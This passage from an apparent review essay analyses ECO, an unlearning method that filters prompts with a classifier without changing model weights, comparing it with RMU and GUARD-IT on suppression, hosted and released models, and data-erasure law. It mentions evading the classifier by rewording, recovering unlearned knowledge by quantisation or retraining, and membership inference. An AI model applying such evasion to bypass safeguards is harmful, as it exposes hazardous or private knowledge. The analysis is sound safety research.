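A more basic objection is that even with a perfect classifier, ECO would only suppress knowledge, not unlearn it. On this view, a model has unlearned something only if it no longer contains it. ECO changes no weights, so the model still contains everything it did before.

ECO leaves the weights unchanged, and Liu and colleagues describe it as imposing an "unlearned state" on an intact model. They reject the requirement that the knowledge be gone, because their users see only the system's outputs, not its weights. In their view, users are as well protected as if the knowledge had been removed, provided nothing they can observe distinguishes the system from a retained model.

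Thaker and colleagues accept part of this reply. They consider it reasonable to include methods that inspect or modify prompts and answers when users have only API access and the definition does not require matching weights. But under this reply, the classifier's errors count as failures by ECO's own definition, because someone who asks about two authors at once, or whose wording gets past the classifier, can see a difference from the retained model.

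Thaker and colleagues also recommend keeping "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data, and calling the suppression of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". By this definition, WMDP does not test unlearning, whether the method is ECO or RMU, because the goal is to block hazardous knowledge wherever the model got it. The TOFU and copyright tasks would still count, since both start from known texts. On those tasks, ECO hides the texts' influence on the model's answers but does not remove it from the weights.

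Supporters of ECO can answer that methods which change the weights often leave the knowledge recoverable too. Ren and colleagues classed RMU, one such method, as suppression in their 2025 survey. Turani and colleagues note that compressing an edited model by storing its weights less precisely can restore some of the unlearned knowledge.

Like a classifier, RMU can also react to a trigger. Thaker and colleagues took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts used for unlearning. RMU's accuracy in college biology fell by nearly 30%. The original model generally did better after the change, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out.

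This comparison weakens the case for preferring RMU, but it doesn't show that ECO removes any knowledge. It also doesn't account for the work, such as further training, needed to recover knowledge from an edited model. That recovery may be only partly successful, whereas ECO leaves the original model intact.

### A hosted model

ECO is most suitable when a company runs the model on its own servers. Customers cannot access the weights, so the risk depends on how often the classifier fails and how much harm each failure does. An occasional leaked passage may be tolerable if the aim is to stop a chatbot from reciting a novel, but when the aim is to withhold hazardous knowledge, one full answer to the wrong person could matter more than thousands of successful blocks.

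Liu and colleagues are unclear about how far ECO is meant to protect against deliberate attacks. Their threat model, which describes whom a defence must withstand, includes users who try to get around the classifier or the language model's safeguards. But they list as a limitation that ECO does not address motivated adversaries who try to compromise either one, and they suggest training the classifier on adversarial prompts. The tests on reworded prompts cover some of these attempts, but not those by an attacker who adapts to the classifier's responses.

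The company still holds the original weights. If someone stole them, ECO would offer no protection, whereas a method that changes the weights would offer some if the company had not kept a copy of the originals.

### A released model

Liu and colleagues concede that ECO cannot protect a model whose weights are public. For future work, they suggest building the classifier into the language model. That might make the classifier harder to remove, but they did not test the idea. Turani and colleagues accept the same limit for GUARD-IT, which they describe as a complement to removing knowledge from the weights of a released model, not a replacement for it.

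This limits what the experiment on 100 models can show. ECO has to alter a model's embeddings, so the researchers needed models they could run themselves, including public ones such as Llama, OLMo and Zephyr. A company hosting a public model that contains hazardous knowledge could use ECO to keep its own service from answering questions about it, but anyone could download the same model and ask it directly. Editing the weights after release would not help either, since the original copies would still be in circulation.

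### A demand for erasure

Liu and colleagues present ECO partly as a way to handle people's requests that companies erase personal data a language model has memorised. They write that the General Data Protection Regulation "requires the removal of users' data post-training", and that the ability to unlearn specific information is paramount for complying with such laws.

In an appendix, however, they say they do not consider "the privacy aspect of unlearning" and that their threat model excludes privacy risks. This is one reason they did not run membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. They also point out that the best attacks require training many extra models and that existing attacks on language models barely beat guessing.

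These statements are partly compatible. Their threat model covers a chatbot that reveals sensitive details about a person, and the appendix may use "privacy" more narrowly to mean hiding whether a record was in the training data. But unusual answers about a person could reveal that the system had been trained to recognise that person. This is a similar privacy risk, and they did not measure how well ECO avoids it.

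The results for GUARD-IT suggest that ECO should be tested with membership inference attacks, which try to tell forget-set texts from unseen ones. Turani and colleagues ran five such attacks on a TOFU model, scored so that 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The attacks scored about 1.00 before unlearning, and four of them fell to about 0.25 with GUARD-IT. GUARD-IT had made the forgotten texts look less familiar than texts the model had never seen, so an attacker who knew this could reverse the test and score about 0.75. ECO could leave a similar trace, since its random noise made the true TOFU answers about 500 times less probable than they were in the retained model.

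ECO could help a company comply with an erasure request if the law requires only that its service stop disclosing the data, to the extent that the classifier catches the relevant prompts. It would not satisfy a law that requires erasing the data from the model itself, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

ECO also creates a new record of the person. To recognise prompts about someone, the classifier must learn from material about them, and Liu and colleagues trained it on the entire forget set for the TOFU and copyright tasks. A company that retrained a shared classifier for each new request would have reason to keep the earlier material, including data people had asked it to erase. Even if it deleted that material, the classifier would still react to their names. Turani and colleagues acknowledge this problem in GUARD-IT, which stores activations that also come from the forget set, and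 say the company must protect those activations too.
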